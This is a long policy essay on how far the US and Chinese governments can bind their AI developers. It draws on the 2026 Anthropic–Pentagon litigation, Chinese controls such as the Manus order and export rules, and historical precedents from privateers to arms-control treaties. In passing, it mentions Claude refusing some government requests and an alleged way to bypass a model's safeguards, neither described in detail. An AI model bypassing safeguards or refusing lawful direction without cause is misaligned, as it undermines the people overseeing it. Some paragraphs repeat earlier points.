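Anthropic's dispute with the department has tested how hard the government can press a developer that refuses its terms. The facts come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out what neither side disputed.

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In fall 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop all its limits on use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

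On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

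Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defense. On March 3 he made formal designations under two statutes, section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic sued in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

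| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California district court | Blocked the government's actions while the case continued |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, but sped up the case |
| August 27 | California district court | Found the section 3252 designation, the contractor ban and several agencies' orders unlawful |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act, 2–1 |

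Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had given it no proper chance to respond. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the department had first claimed that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the department had it. The day after the formal designation, a senior official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

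Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, which relied on *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no power to tell every agency to stop using the company's products. She held that Anthropic's brief references to procurement law did not show that he had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Her ruling also left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act, which refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. The majority decided that the government need not show malice. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests. They attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and found no link to Anthropic's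 public criticism. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the act required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the department, arguing that the armed forces can't depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Seventeen former national security officials disagree, and told the D.C. Circuit that its ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

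Thayer's point justifies choosing another supplier. It doesn't justify the wider ban on contractors, which Lin found that no statute allowed.

The designation under the 2018 act and Lin's injunction against the other measures both remain in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would grant the request, noting that it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

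The courts have considered whether the government may exclude Anthropic, but not whether it may force the company to supply a model. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and he may not have needed to, because Anthropic's refusal did not cut the government off from the technology. He told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the break.

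The record also shows that a company can do little after delivery. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and it can't change or switch off a deployed model. Its two bans are only contract terms that it has no technical means of enforcing. The company's refusal can therefore protect a rival only if it comes before delivery or is trained into the model.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the second kind of protection riskier for developers to offer. If a developer built respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model on its own initiative, the department could now argue that the model might refuse an order in wartime and exclude the company for that reason. The government could still ask for such a model, as Patell and Guest suggest, but a company that wants defense contracts has less reason to offer one without being asked.

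### The Fable 5 restriction

Another test came in June 2026, when Anthropic announced Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. Mythos had unusual hacking skills, and Anthropic had offered it only to selected partners. The government then had the company temporarily restrict access to Fable 5.

Paul Triolo, an analyst of US–China technology policy, describes the episode in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards but had given no evidence. The company thought the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. According to press reports, Amazon Web Services, which hosts Anthropic's models, had alerted the government. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on September 1.

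Triolo thinks that officials, intelligence agencies, cloud companies and developers improvised the decision together, and he finds it unclear who had the authority to make it. His account depends on press reports and Anthropic's statement, and the government has kept many of the details secret. The account suggests that Washington can delay a release when the developer cooperates, but it doesn't establish that Washington could have stopped a developer that went to court.

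A foreign government might find such informal influence reassuring in an emergency, but it couldn't count on that influence, because nobody has published rules for when Washington would step in again.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which makes the Grok models) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls to track what their AI can do, teams to run the controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

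Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the commitments are voluntary, but that such promises can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court deciding whether a developer had been careless might look at what its competitors had promised to do. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that mislead consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as misleading them. Both routes protect people who deal with the companies in the United States, but a foreign government would have trouble using either.

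On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead. Clayton must also plan responses to threats that AI makes possible, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. Coordinating agencies doesn't by itself give the Force power over companies.

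The Force met the six companies on December 3. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they agreed on. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to have" a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

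These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, but the companies still choose their own auditors, and their own boards judge whether they have complied. The commitments concern the safety of the models, so a company could meet all of them and still supply a model for use against a foreign state.

### From visibility to operational integration

Triolo expects the government to gain control of AI developers gradually, without taking ownership, a process often called soft nationalization. In his first stage, visibility, developers must report on their models and computing power. In the second, conditional permission, officials have a say in risky releases and who may use a model. In the third, operational integration, developers build classified systems, depend on military contracts and give the government priority. He thinks outright nationalization would become a serious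 option only if the government found these stages inadequate or a crisis struck.

Triolo describes the June order as giving the state access without formal control, which matches the press reports. His sequence of stages fits the record less well. He treats visibility as mandatory reporting, but the main federal arrangements are voluntary, and Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement.

Meanwhile, integration is well under way. Judge Lin's order records that the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and has used dedicated Claude models since March 2025. Agencies kept working with Anthropic on Mythos after the designation. Triolo cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

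The government has therefore moved further in using the companies' models than in regulating the companies. For a rival, this is close to the worst order for these stages, because the state can already use much of the models' capability but has gained little legal power to stop a company from misusing it.

Triolo thinks several developments could speed up the process, including a model with alarming abilities, heavy military dependence on AI or a Chinese breakthrough. He also mentions Trump's interest in taking public stakes in the developers, as the government has done with the chipmaker Intel. With a large enough stake, the government would have a vote in a company without seizing it, though other shareholders could still sue over decisions that harmed them.

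### Promises Washington could enforce today

Some promises to a foreign state would have real law behind them.

| Promise | Means available now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| American companies won't break into your computers or organize an armed attack on you | Criminal law | Applies after the harm, and generally requires intent |
| American companies won't export certain chips or closed models to a named country | Export controls | The Commerce Department can change the rules quickly |
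| Our agencies will buy only models that meet a standard of restraint | Procurement terms | Covers only what the agencies buy |
| American companies will have their models audited | The White House Accord | Voluntary |
| American companies won't build models above a certain capability | No general power without a new statute | Congress would have to act |

Existing criminal law restrains AI companies more than the debate over AI statutes suggests. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into many computers, both in the United States and abroad. The Neutrality Act, which dates from the 1790s, makes it a crime to launch a military expedition from American soil against a country at peace with the United States. A president could truthfully tell a rival that an American executive who ordered an attack would risk prison.

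Prosecutors would struggle to use these laws if an AI system broke into a foreign network without anyone at the company intending it. The president can also pardon federal crimes. The computer-crime law exempts the lawfully authorized work of American intelligence agencies, so it restrains a company acting alone but not one working on an authorized government operation.

Export rules would help the government keep a promise not to arm a rival's enemies. They are a poor way to limit the lead itself, because they keep technology inside the country that has the advantage.

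A president would need legislation from Congress to enforce a promise about what companies may build. If Congress passed a licensing law with penalties, a later president could not repeal it without Congress's agreement, and the companies would still have a legal duty even if he had lost interest in the promise. Without such a law, a president who made this promise would be relying on the companies' consent.

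## How far can the Chinese government bind its AI companies?

Chinese developers could catch up with the American leaders, so an agreement between the two countries would need a promise from Beijing as well. Foreign observers often assume that Beijing could easily enforce that promise, because the Communist Party can pressure any Chinese company and the courts won't stop it. Published laws and orders support part of this assumption, and the rest is inference.

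### The tools and the evidence for them

| Tool | Legal basis | What is public about its use on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of AI services | Generative AI rules of 2023 | Official lists of registered services |
| Data and cybersecurity reviews | Cybersecurity Law (2017), Data Security Law (2021) | Press reports of an investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot |
| Security review of foreign purchases | Foreign Investment Law (2020), review rules (2021) | An order cancelling the sale of Manus |
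| Export licensing | Catalogue of restricted technologies | A draft covering large AI models, with registration already compulsory |
| Limits on staff travel | Exit and entry rules of September 2026 | Press reports based on unnamed sources |
| Help for intelligence agencies | National Intelligence Law (2017) | Requests are secret |
| Party organizations and state shareholdings | Company Law, Party constitution | Their existence, but seldom their influence |
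| Allocation of computing power | Government plans | Plans and subsidies |

Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway opinion has had to assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Companies must explain how their apps work and keep officials up to date, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, though some influential ones have persuaded the government to change draft rules. The 2023 rules don't cover systems that companies keep for their own use, which a rival afraid of a secret breakthrough would worry about most.

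Foreign officials often cite the National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to assist intelligence work "in accordance with law," and Article 14 lets the agencies ask for that help. The law doesn't specify how much they may demand, so the common claim that a Chinese company must hand over anything on request is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a company that refused would have little hope of winning in a Chinese court. Even on the broadest reading, the law only helps the state obtain a company's technology and doesn't stop the state or the company from misusing it.

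Party members in a private company can form a Party organization, and the Company Law requires the company to support that organization's activities. The state also buys small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. More recently the state has moved to invest in DeepSeek, which an opinion article in The Wire China interprets as a way to coordinate the company's products with the rest of the AI supply chain. Outsiders can see the stakes but usually can't tell whether officials use them to overrule managers.

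The evidence on computing power is thinner. In The Cairo Review, Triolo describes Chinese plans that include state purchases of computing services and a national system for monitoring and dispatching capacity. A government that controlled most of the supply could cut off a disobedient developer, but these plans don't show that Beijing has done so. Trump has said that Beijing refuses to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wants them to develop their own, according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Giving up such chips would hurt the companies, so their obedience would be good evidence of control, but the claim comes from a rival government.

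### The Manus order

Beijing's best-documented intervention concerns Manus, an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks for its users. Engineers at a Beijing company developed an early version. In mid-2025, after raising $75 million in a round led by an American investor, the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December it announced its sale to Meta for a reported $2 billion or more. Neither company had asked Beijing to approve the sale or the move, according to unnamed sources in The Standard's *Blocking of Meta's AI startup buy raises risk*.

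On April 27, 2026, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to revoke it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). In its order, the office gave no reasons and did not name any company.

A Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis, published by Chambers, explains how Beijing could intervene in a sale between an American and a Singaporean company. The Foreign Investment Law covers "indirect" investment, so officials could treat the sale as a foreign purchase of a project with Chinese roots. The law also rules out any appeal. The commerce ministry said in January that it would examine the deal under the rules on exports, data transfers and outbound investment, but it published no finding under any of them, so the security review is the only power Beijing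 is confirmed to have used.

At first it was unclear whether Beijing could enforce the order. *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* (The Decoder) cites a person briefed on the government's thinking, who called the order mainly a warning because a completed deal is hard to undo. But by June, Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again.

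Beijing could also put pressure on Manus's founders personally. Officials summoned two of its co-founders to Beijing in March and later barred them from leaving the country, according to five sources cited in Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Nobody has shown that this pressure is why Meta complied.

The outcome contrasts with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company could fight back in court. But Manus didn't develop its own AI models, so the case is better evidence of the government's control over who may own a Chinese company than of its control over what a frontier developer may do with its models. The order also couldn't take away what Meta's engineers had learned.

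### Keeping engineers at home

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. The agencies choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Beijing had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but seldom by people at private firms.

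By late September the limits had reportedly spread to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short holidays. The legal basis is now clearer, because exit and entry rules that took effect on September 15 let officials stop people who might endanger the country's industrial or technological security (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). The rules are public, but accounts of how officials apply them to AI staff come from anonymous sources.

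### Steering before seizure

Triolo thinks the common belief in Washington that Beijing could nationalize its leading AI companies overnight is partly true but mostly misleading. Beijing has so many ways to direct companies that it has little need to own them, and a takeover could ruin what makes them useful. The leading developers depend on top engineers, commercial customers, open research and the freedom to experiment. A nationalized developer that lost its best researchers, or had to wait for bureaucrats, could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Chinese policy documents emphasize pay, job mobility and support for private firms, which Triolo takes as a sign that officials understand this.

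He expects Beijing to take harder measures in situations such as a crisis over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, an indispensable company resisting guidance, or developers moving their computing out of Beijing's reach. He expects the same if evidence showed that the United States had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on companies whose interests differed from the state's. Even in these cases, he thinks Beijing would start with stricter licensing, compulsory government access and limits on foreign use of models.

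Later events fit much of this. Beijing has proposed limits on exporting models but has not taken over a developer. Sources in *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models*, a July Reuters report carried by Business Standard, said officials also worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests.

The travel limits fit Triolo's argument less well. Beijing imposed them even though they could make recruitment harder and push ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers. The argument rests on policy documents and on what Beijing stands to lose, so it explains the government's caution to date better than it predicts what a frightened government would do.

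From a rival's perspective, Beijing could probably obtain a company's model whether it steers the company or seizes it. The difference matters more for the risk of unauthorized harm, because a company that the state only steers still runs its own systems from day to day.

### What Beijing didn't prevent

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of misusing Claude. It alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had secretly passed their users' requests to Claude. Moonshot sent more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, and DeepSeek sent more than 12.1 million in two weeks of July, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*. Some of the requests came from engineers working on a Chinese police case-management system. Others involved footage from surveillance cameras near military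 facilities in Chengdu.

The Cyberspace Administration reportedly summoned all seven companies, then sent officials to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot to question executives and staff. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, the regulator feared that the two had broken data security law by leaking military, police and corporate information to the United States. The account of the investigation comes from unnamed sources, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

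If the allegations are true, two of China's best-known developers sent sensitive data to an American company for weeks, and the regulator seems to have acted only after that company published a report. Beijing could get into the developers' offices quickly once it knew what to look for. To keep a promise of restraint, it would have to notice a problem before it did harm, and perhaps without a foreign competitor's help.

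Manus moved to Singapore without permission, and Beijing intervened only after the company's sale to Meta. Officials have since opened investigations into other AI startups that had already moved abroad, according to the July Reuters report.

Local governments also follow their own interests. More than thirty provincial governments are backing AI companies, hoping to produce the next DeepSeek, often in tension with Beijing's priorities, according to War on the Rocks. This is weaker evidence, because a province can waste money on a local favorite without breaking any central rule. The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China is weaker still, because the smugglers mostly break American export rules.

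### Weights that nobody can recall

Controlling a company doesn't give Beijing control over model weights the company has already published. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model on their own machines and retrain it to drop its safeguards. The developer can't monitor the copies or switch them off. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. The government could punish the developer and order Chinese websites to delete the files, but it couldn't remove copies already abroad.

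Running the largest models is harder than storing them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the hardware to run the most capable ones at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. Most individuals can't afford that, but governments, large companies and well-funded criminals can, and smaller users can rent the machines.

Most of the leading open models of 2026 are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 and the GLM models from Z.ai. Webster argues that Beijing has the power to stop such releases, so it must have found the risk acceptable so far. He doesn't think Beijing's position is settled. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable.

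The commerce ministry was already discussing limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by then. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive models.

The draft that the ministry published on October 16 is milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to the export-control catalogue, including the weights of models above certain thresholds. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that these thresholds include two trillion parameters, 10^26 computing operations and a place in the world's top ten. Press accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on "important data," which the government defines by the harm a leak could do. If this is required, many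 large models might escape the controls.

Exporters of the listed technologies have had to register in advance since the day of publication. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for such an interim system and suggests that Beijing is collecting information before it decides what to license.

China's draft export controls on AI technology would grant automatic licenses to open-source work and exempt technology already public through open-source releases, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Beijing would therefore learn more about future releases without necessarily stopping them, and the controls wouldn't affect models that people abroad have already downloaded.

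### A promise about "our" AI

If Beijing promised that Chinese AI would never harm another state's survival or sovereignty, it could order its companies not to attack anyone. It could also cut off their foreign customers and probably stop the next release of weights. But even if Beijing were sincere, it couldn't control a criminal group in a third country that had already downloaded Kimi K3. If 100 such groups could each run a capable open model, and each had an independent 0.2 percent chance of doing serious harm with it, the chance that at least one did would be about 18 percent.

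The victim would also struggle to assign blame, because tracing an attack to a Chinese model would not show who used the model. A Chinese agency could use an open model and blame foreign criminals, and another country's agency could use the same model and let China take the blame.

American companies release open models too. OpenAI published two in August 2025, and Meta and Nvidia have released others. A promise from Washington about "American AI" would fail in the same way.

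Either government could make a narrower promise that covered its own conduct, the systems its companies run and the models they have yet to release. The promise would not cover models already published, but a state can hardly build a decisive advantage on a model that its rival has also downloaded, unless it has far more computing power to run it. The advantage would more likely come from models that a company keeps to itself. If Beijing stopped its companies from releasing weights to prevent misuse, it would have more control over Chinese AI, but its rivals would have more reason to fear a lead built on private models.

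## How have earlier governments made promises on behalf of private firms?

Governments have had to vouch before for private firms and people they did not directly command. Shipowners once ran private warships, and companies now launch satellites and make chemicals that an army could use as weapons.

### Privateers and prize courts

A privateer was a privately owned warship with a government license, called a letter of marque, to capture enemy merchant ships in wartime and keep the proceeds. About 700 privateers sailed for the American side in the Revolution, when the official navy had about 100 ships, according to *Privateers! Their History and Future* (Tabarrok and Nowrasteh, 2015). Privateers worked for profit, so neutral countries feared for their ships. A government that wanted those countries to stay neutral had to promise that its privateers would leave their ships alone.

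In the War of 1812, the United States backed this promise with *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*. Before getting a license, a ship's owners had to post a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 if the crew was larger than 150, guaranteed by two people with no stake in the ship. The bond covered any damage the crew did in breach of American law, treaties or official instructions. Captains also had to keep a journal and hand it to customs officers in port, and the president could revoke a license at any time.

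Fitting out a typical privateer cost about $25,000, so the smaller bond was about a fifth of that. A court could also sell the ship to pay damages.

The prize courts probably mattered more than the bonds, because a privateer could not lawfully unload or sell a captured ship until a court had ruled the capture valid. The court examined the ship's papers and questioned its crew. If the captor had no good reason for the seizure, the court could return the ship and award damages. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh report that a court threw out the first two American captures of the war because the captains of the captured ships had not had a chance to learn that it had begun.

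Foreigners could also use the courts. After the war, some Americans illegally joined privateers that the new Latin American governments had licensed against Spain. Arlyck's *Plaintiffs v. Privateers* (2012) opens with the Spanish consul in Boston, who had sued in federal court over a captured Spanish ship that had turned up in Massachusetts. The United States had failed to stop its citizens from joining the privateers, but victims could seek redress without relying on the president's goodwill.

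The rules worked less well where the owners' interests differed from the government's. A privateer far from a friendly port often ransomed a captured ship, which could then go on trading for the enemy. Congress banned ransoms in 1813 and began paying privateers half the value of any armed British vessel they destroyed.

### The Declaration of Paris

In 1856, the seven governments that had just settled the Crimean War agreed to give up privateers. Their *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, usually called the Declaration of Paris, states that "Privateering is, and remains, abolished." It bound governments only in their dealings with others that joined, and 45 nations eventually did.

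The 1856 Declaration of Paris abolished privateering. Governments could easily keep this promise by no longer issuing licenses, because a private raider without one was a pirate. Commanders took the promise seriously. During the war between Italy and Austria in 1866, naval instructions printed in The Edinburgh Gazette reminded officers that both countries had signed the declaration. Prussia came closer to breaking the promise in 1870, when it planned a volunteer navy of private ships under naval discipline. France called this privateering under another name. A state that promises to restrain private holders can always try to reclassify them as its own forces.

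The United States refused to join. According to Michael J. Crawford, a historian at the US Navy's history office, it reasoned that with a large merchant fleet and a small navy, it would have to rely on privateers in a war, while an enemy with a big navy would lose little by giving them up. Secretary of State William Marcy offered to sign if the powers also exempted private property at sea from capture by navies. Britain resisted, and the next American president suspended the talks.

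After the Confederacy announced in 1861 that it would use privateers, Secretary of State William Seward offered to join the Declaration of Paris without Marcy's condition. He hoped that the other signatories would then treat the Confederates as bound too. Britain refused to do so, and Seward dropped the offer. The United States renounced privateering only by implication, in 1961, when it joined a convention on the high seas.

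The United States has commissioned no privateers since the War of 1812, though it refused to sign the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which banned privateering. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh explain the wider decline partly by money and technology. Governments could now afford permanent navies, and converted merchant ships could not compete with modern warships. The countries that signed the declaration were therefore giving up a practice they needed less each year.

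### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

When the space age began, governments owned nearly all satellites, but American companies wanted to enter the business. In July 1962, NASA launched AT&T's communications satellite Telstar at the company's expense. That year the Soviet Union proposed that only states should operate in space, but the United States refused to exclude its companies.

An article in The Space Review describes Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty as a compromise that allowed private activity and made governments answer for it directly. Article VI gives states "international responsibility for national activities in outer space," including those of "non-governmental entities," and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by a state. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, so a state has to make sure that its companies don't put any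 there.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty goes further than general international law, under which a state is not usually responsible for what private people do. It also makes member states share responsibility when an international organization operates in space, a position the Soviet side defended in the United Nations drafting talks.

States have sometimes paid for the conduct of private firms. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the raider *Alabama* for the Confederacy. The British government, not the shipbuilders, later paid for the damage, as the Center for Maritime Strategy notes. Britain paid $15.5 million for the *Alabama* and similar ships after an arbitration panel found that it had been careless. Under the 1972 convention on liability for space objects, the state that launches an object must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault,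 so a government can't avoid paying by claiming that it didn't know what a company was doing.

Governments responded by licensing launches and satellites, and at least one company has evaded the rules. In January 2018, the California startup Swarm Technologies put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket, although the Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because it feared they would be too small to track. Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 that December. It had managed to launch without a license, but it needed the commission's approval to use radio frequencies and therefore to do business, much as a privateer needed the prize court. No company has yet caused enough harm in space to seriously test Article VI.

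### Chemical plants

Chemical weapons were harder to control because companies use some of the same ingredients to make ink, pesticides and plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans states from making, keeping or using the weapons. Article VII requires each member to pass criminal laws that apply the ban to all people and companies on its territory and to its citizens abroad.

Chemical companies helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their representatives met the negotiators, including at a 1989 conference of governments and industry in Canberra, and some firms opened their plants for trial inspections. The companies wanted limits on what inspectors could see and protection for trade secrets, and the convention includes both.

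American companies also had a financial reason to support the convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. The industry's main association estimated that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in sales, and it lobbied for the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 to 26 in 1997.

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds companies through their governments. Each member must make annual declarations about relevant chemicals and plants, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, restates in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). In Britain, companies and universities send their figures to the government, which must report on the past year within 90 days of the year's end, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the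 Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

Even plants that make none of the listed chemicals may have to report. The threshold is 200 tonnes a year of many ordinary organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

International inspectors then visit some of the plants. According to an OPCW release in Diplomat Magazine, from when the convention had 191 members, more than 80 countries had such plants and there were 241 industry inspections a year. The pandemic reduced that number, and the OPCW planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025.

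The inspectors have not publicly reported finding a declared commercial plant making weapons, and states committed the best-known breaches since 1997. This record is encouraging, but inspectors visit only sites that governments have declared unless another member demands a special inspection, which none has ever done.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, bought ingredients through its own companies and built a plant to make the nerve gas sarin. It released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, two years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Routine inspections would probably have missed the plant, because the cult would not have declared it.

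The United States weakened its own promise under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires its members to prevent violations on their territory, but it has no inspectors. In 1995, members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, facility visits and investigations. By July 2001, about fifty countries, nearly all of those taking part, favored finishing it, according to the Acronym Institute.

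The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft on July 25. He said it would not make cheating easier to detect and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk," according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The talks collapsed that summer, Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. They might have failed anyway, because several other states were holding out for their own concessions.

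Commercial secrecy was only part of the American case, but it had strong backing from the trade association for American drug companies, which opposed routine visits to plants where nobody suspected a violation. The draft already had an annex on confidentiality, so the dispute was over whether its protections would be good enough.

Drug companies had more to lose from a visit than chemical companies did. A chemical sample reveals what a plant makes, but a competitor still has to work out how to make it cheaply. A sample from a drug company's fermentation tank may contain the engineered microbe itself, which a competitor could grow. Inspectors could also expect to learn less at a drug company, because a laboratory can produce a dangerous amount of a pathogen in ordinary equipment and clean up quickly.

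Shortly after his formal statement, Mahley said that members still had to punish anyone who worked on biological weapons in their territory, according to USINFO. The United States had made such work a crime in 1990. Other countries therefore have this law to rely on, but no regular way to check whether American companies obey it.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

During the Cold War, the United States, most of its allies and Japan promised one another that they would keep militarily useful technology from communist countries. They coordinated through a committee in Paris known as COCOM, which was not based on a treaty and had no power over companies. Each government ran its own export licensing.

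In 1980, the Soviet trade organization Tekmashimport wanted to buy machines that could cut submarine propellers smoothly enough to run quietly. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* links Tekmashimport to the KGB. COCOM barred sales to the Soviet bloc of milling machines that could move their tools along more than two axes. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, wanted the $17 million contract and made the sale anyway. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. According to Tech Monitor, the export papers described a much simpler machine.

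Toshiba Corporation, which owned 50.8 percent of Toshiba Machine, said that it gave its subsidiaries a lot of freedom and had known nothing about the sales. Lawyers it hired concluded that the sales "were authorized at the highest level" of the subsidiary, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

An employee of the trading firm that handled the deal wrote to COCOM in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The affair became public in March 1987, and Japan acknowledged the violations by July after months of stalling, according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*. Norwegian police then found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

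A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives in 1988. It fined the company 2 million yen, or about $16,000, and suspended the executives' prison sentences. Even if the company had earned only 1 percent on the contract, the fine would have been less than a tenth of that profit, so a company certain of being caught would still have made money.

Foreign pressure hurt Toshiba far more. Its chairman and its president resigned, and Congress imposed three-year bans on imports from Toshiba Machine and a Kongsberg trading company and on federal purchases from Toshiba Corporation. According to a 1987 American government paper in the CIA's files, Japan and Norway admitted that their penalties had been too weak and strengthened their laws.

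Even so, the Soviet Union kept the machines. Toshiba claimed that it already had similar French equipment, and how much the sale helped Soviet submarines remains disputed.

### What the successes had in common

| Case | Did the firms accept the rules? | Domestic law | Could outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privateers in 1812 | Yes, as the price of a license | Bonds and prize courts | Yes, in court | Mostly effective against unlawful captures |
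| Private space companies | Yes | Licenses | Launches are easy to see | Has held so far, with little testing |
| Chemical companies | Yes, after helping to shape them | Criminal law and reporting duties | Yes, through inspections | No publicly known breach by a declared plant |
| Biological research and drug companies | Not routine visits | Criminal law in some countries | No regular means | Compliance unknown |
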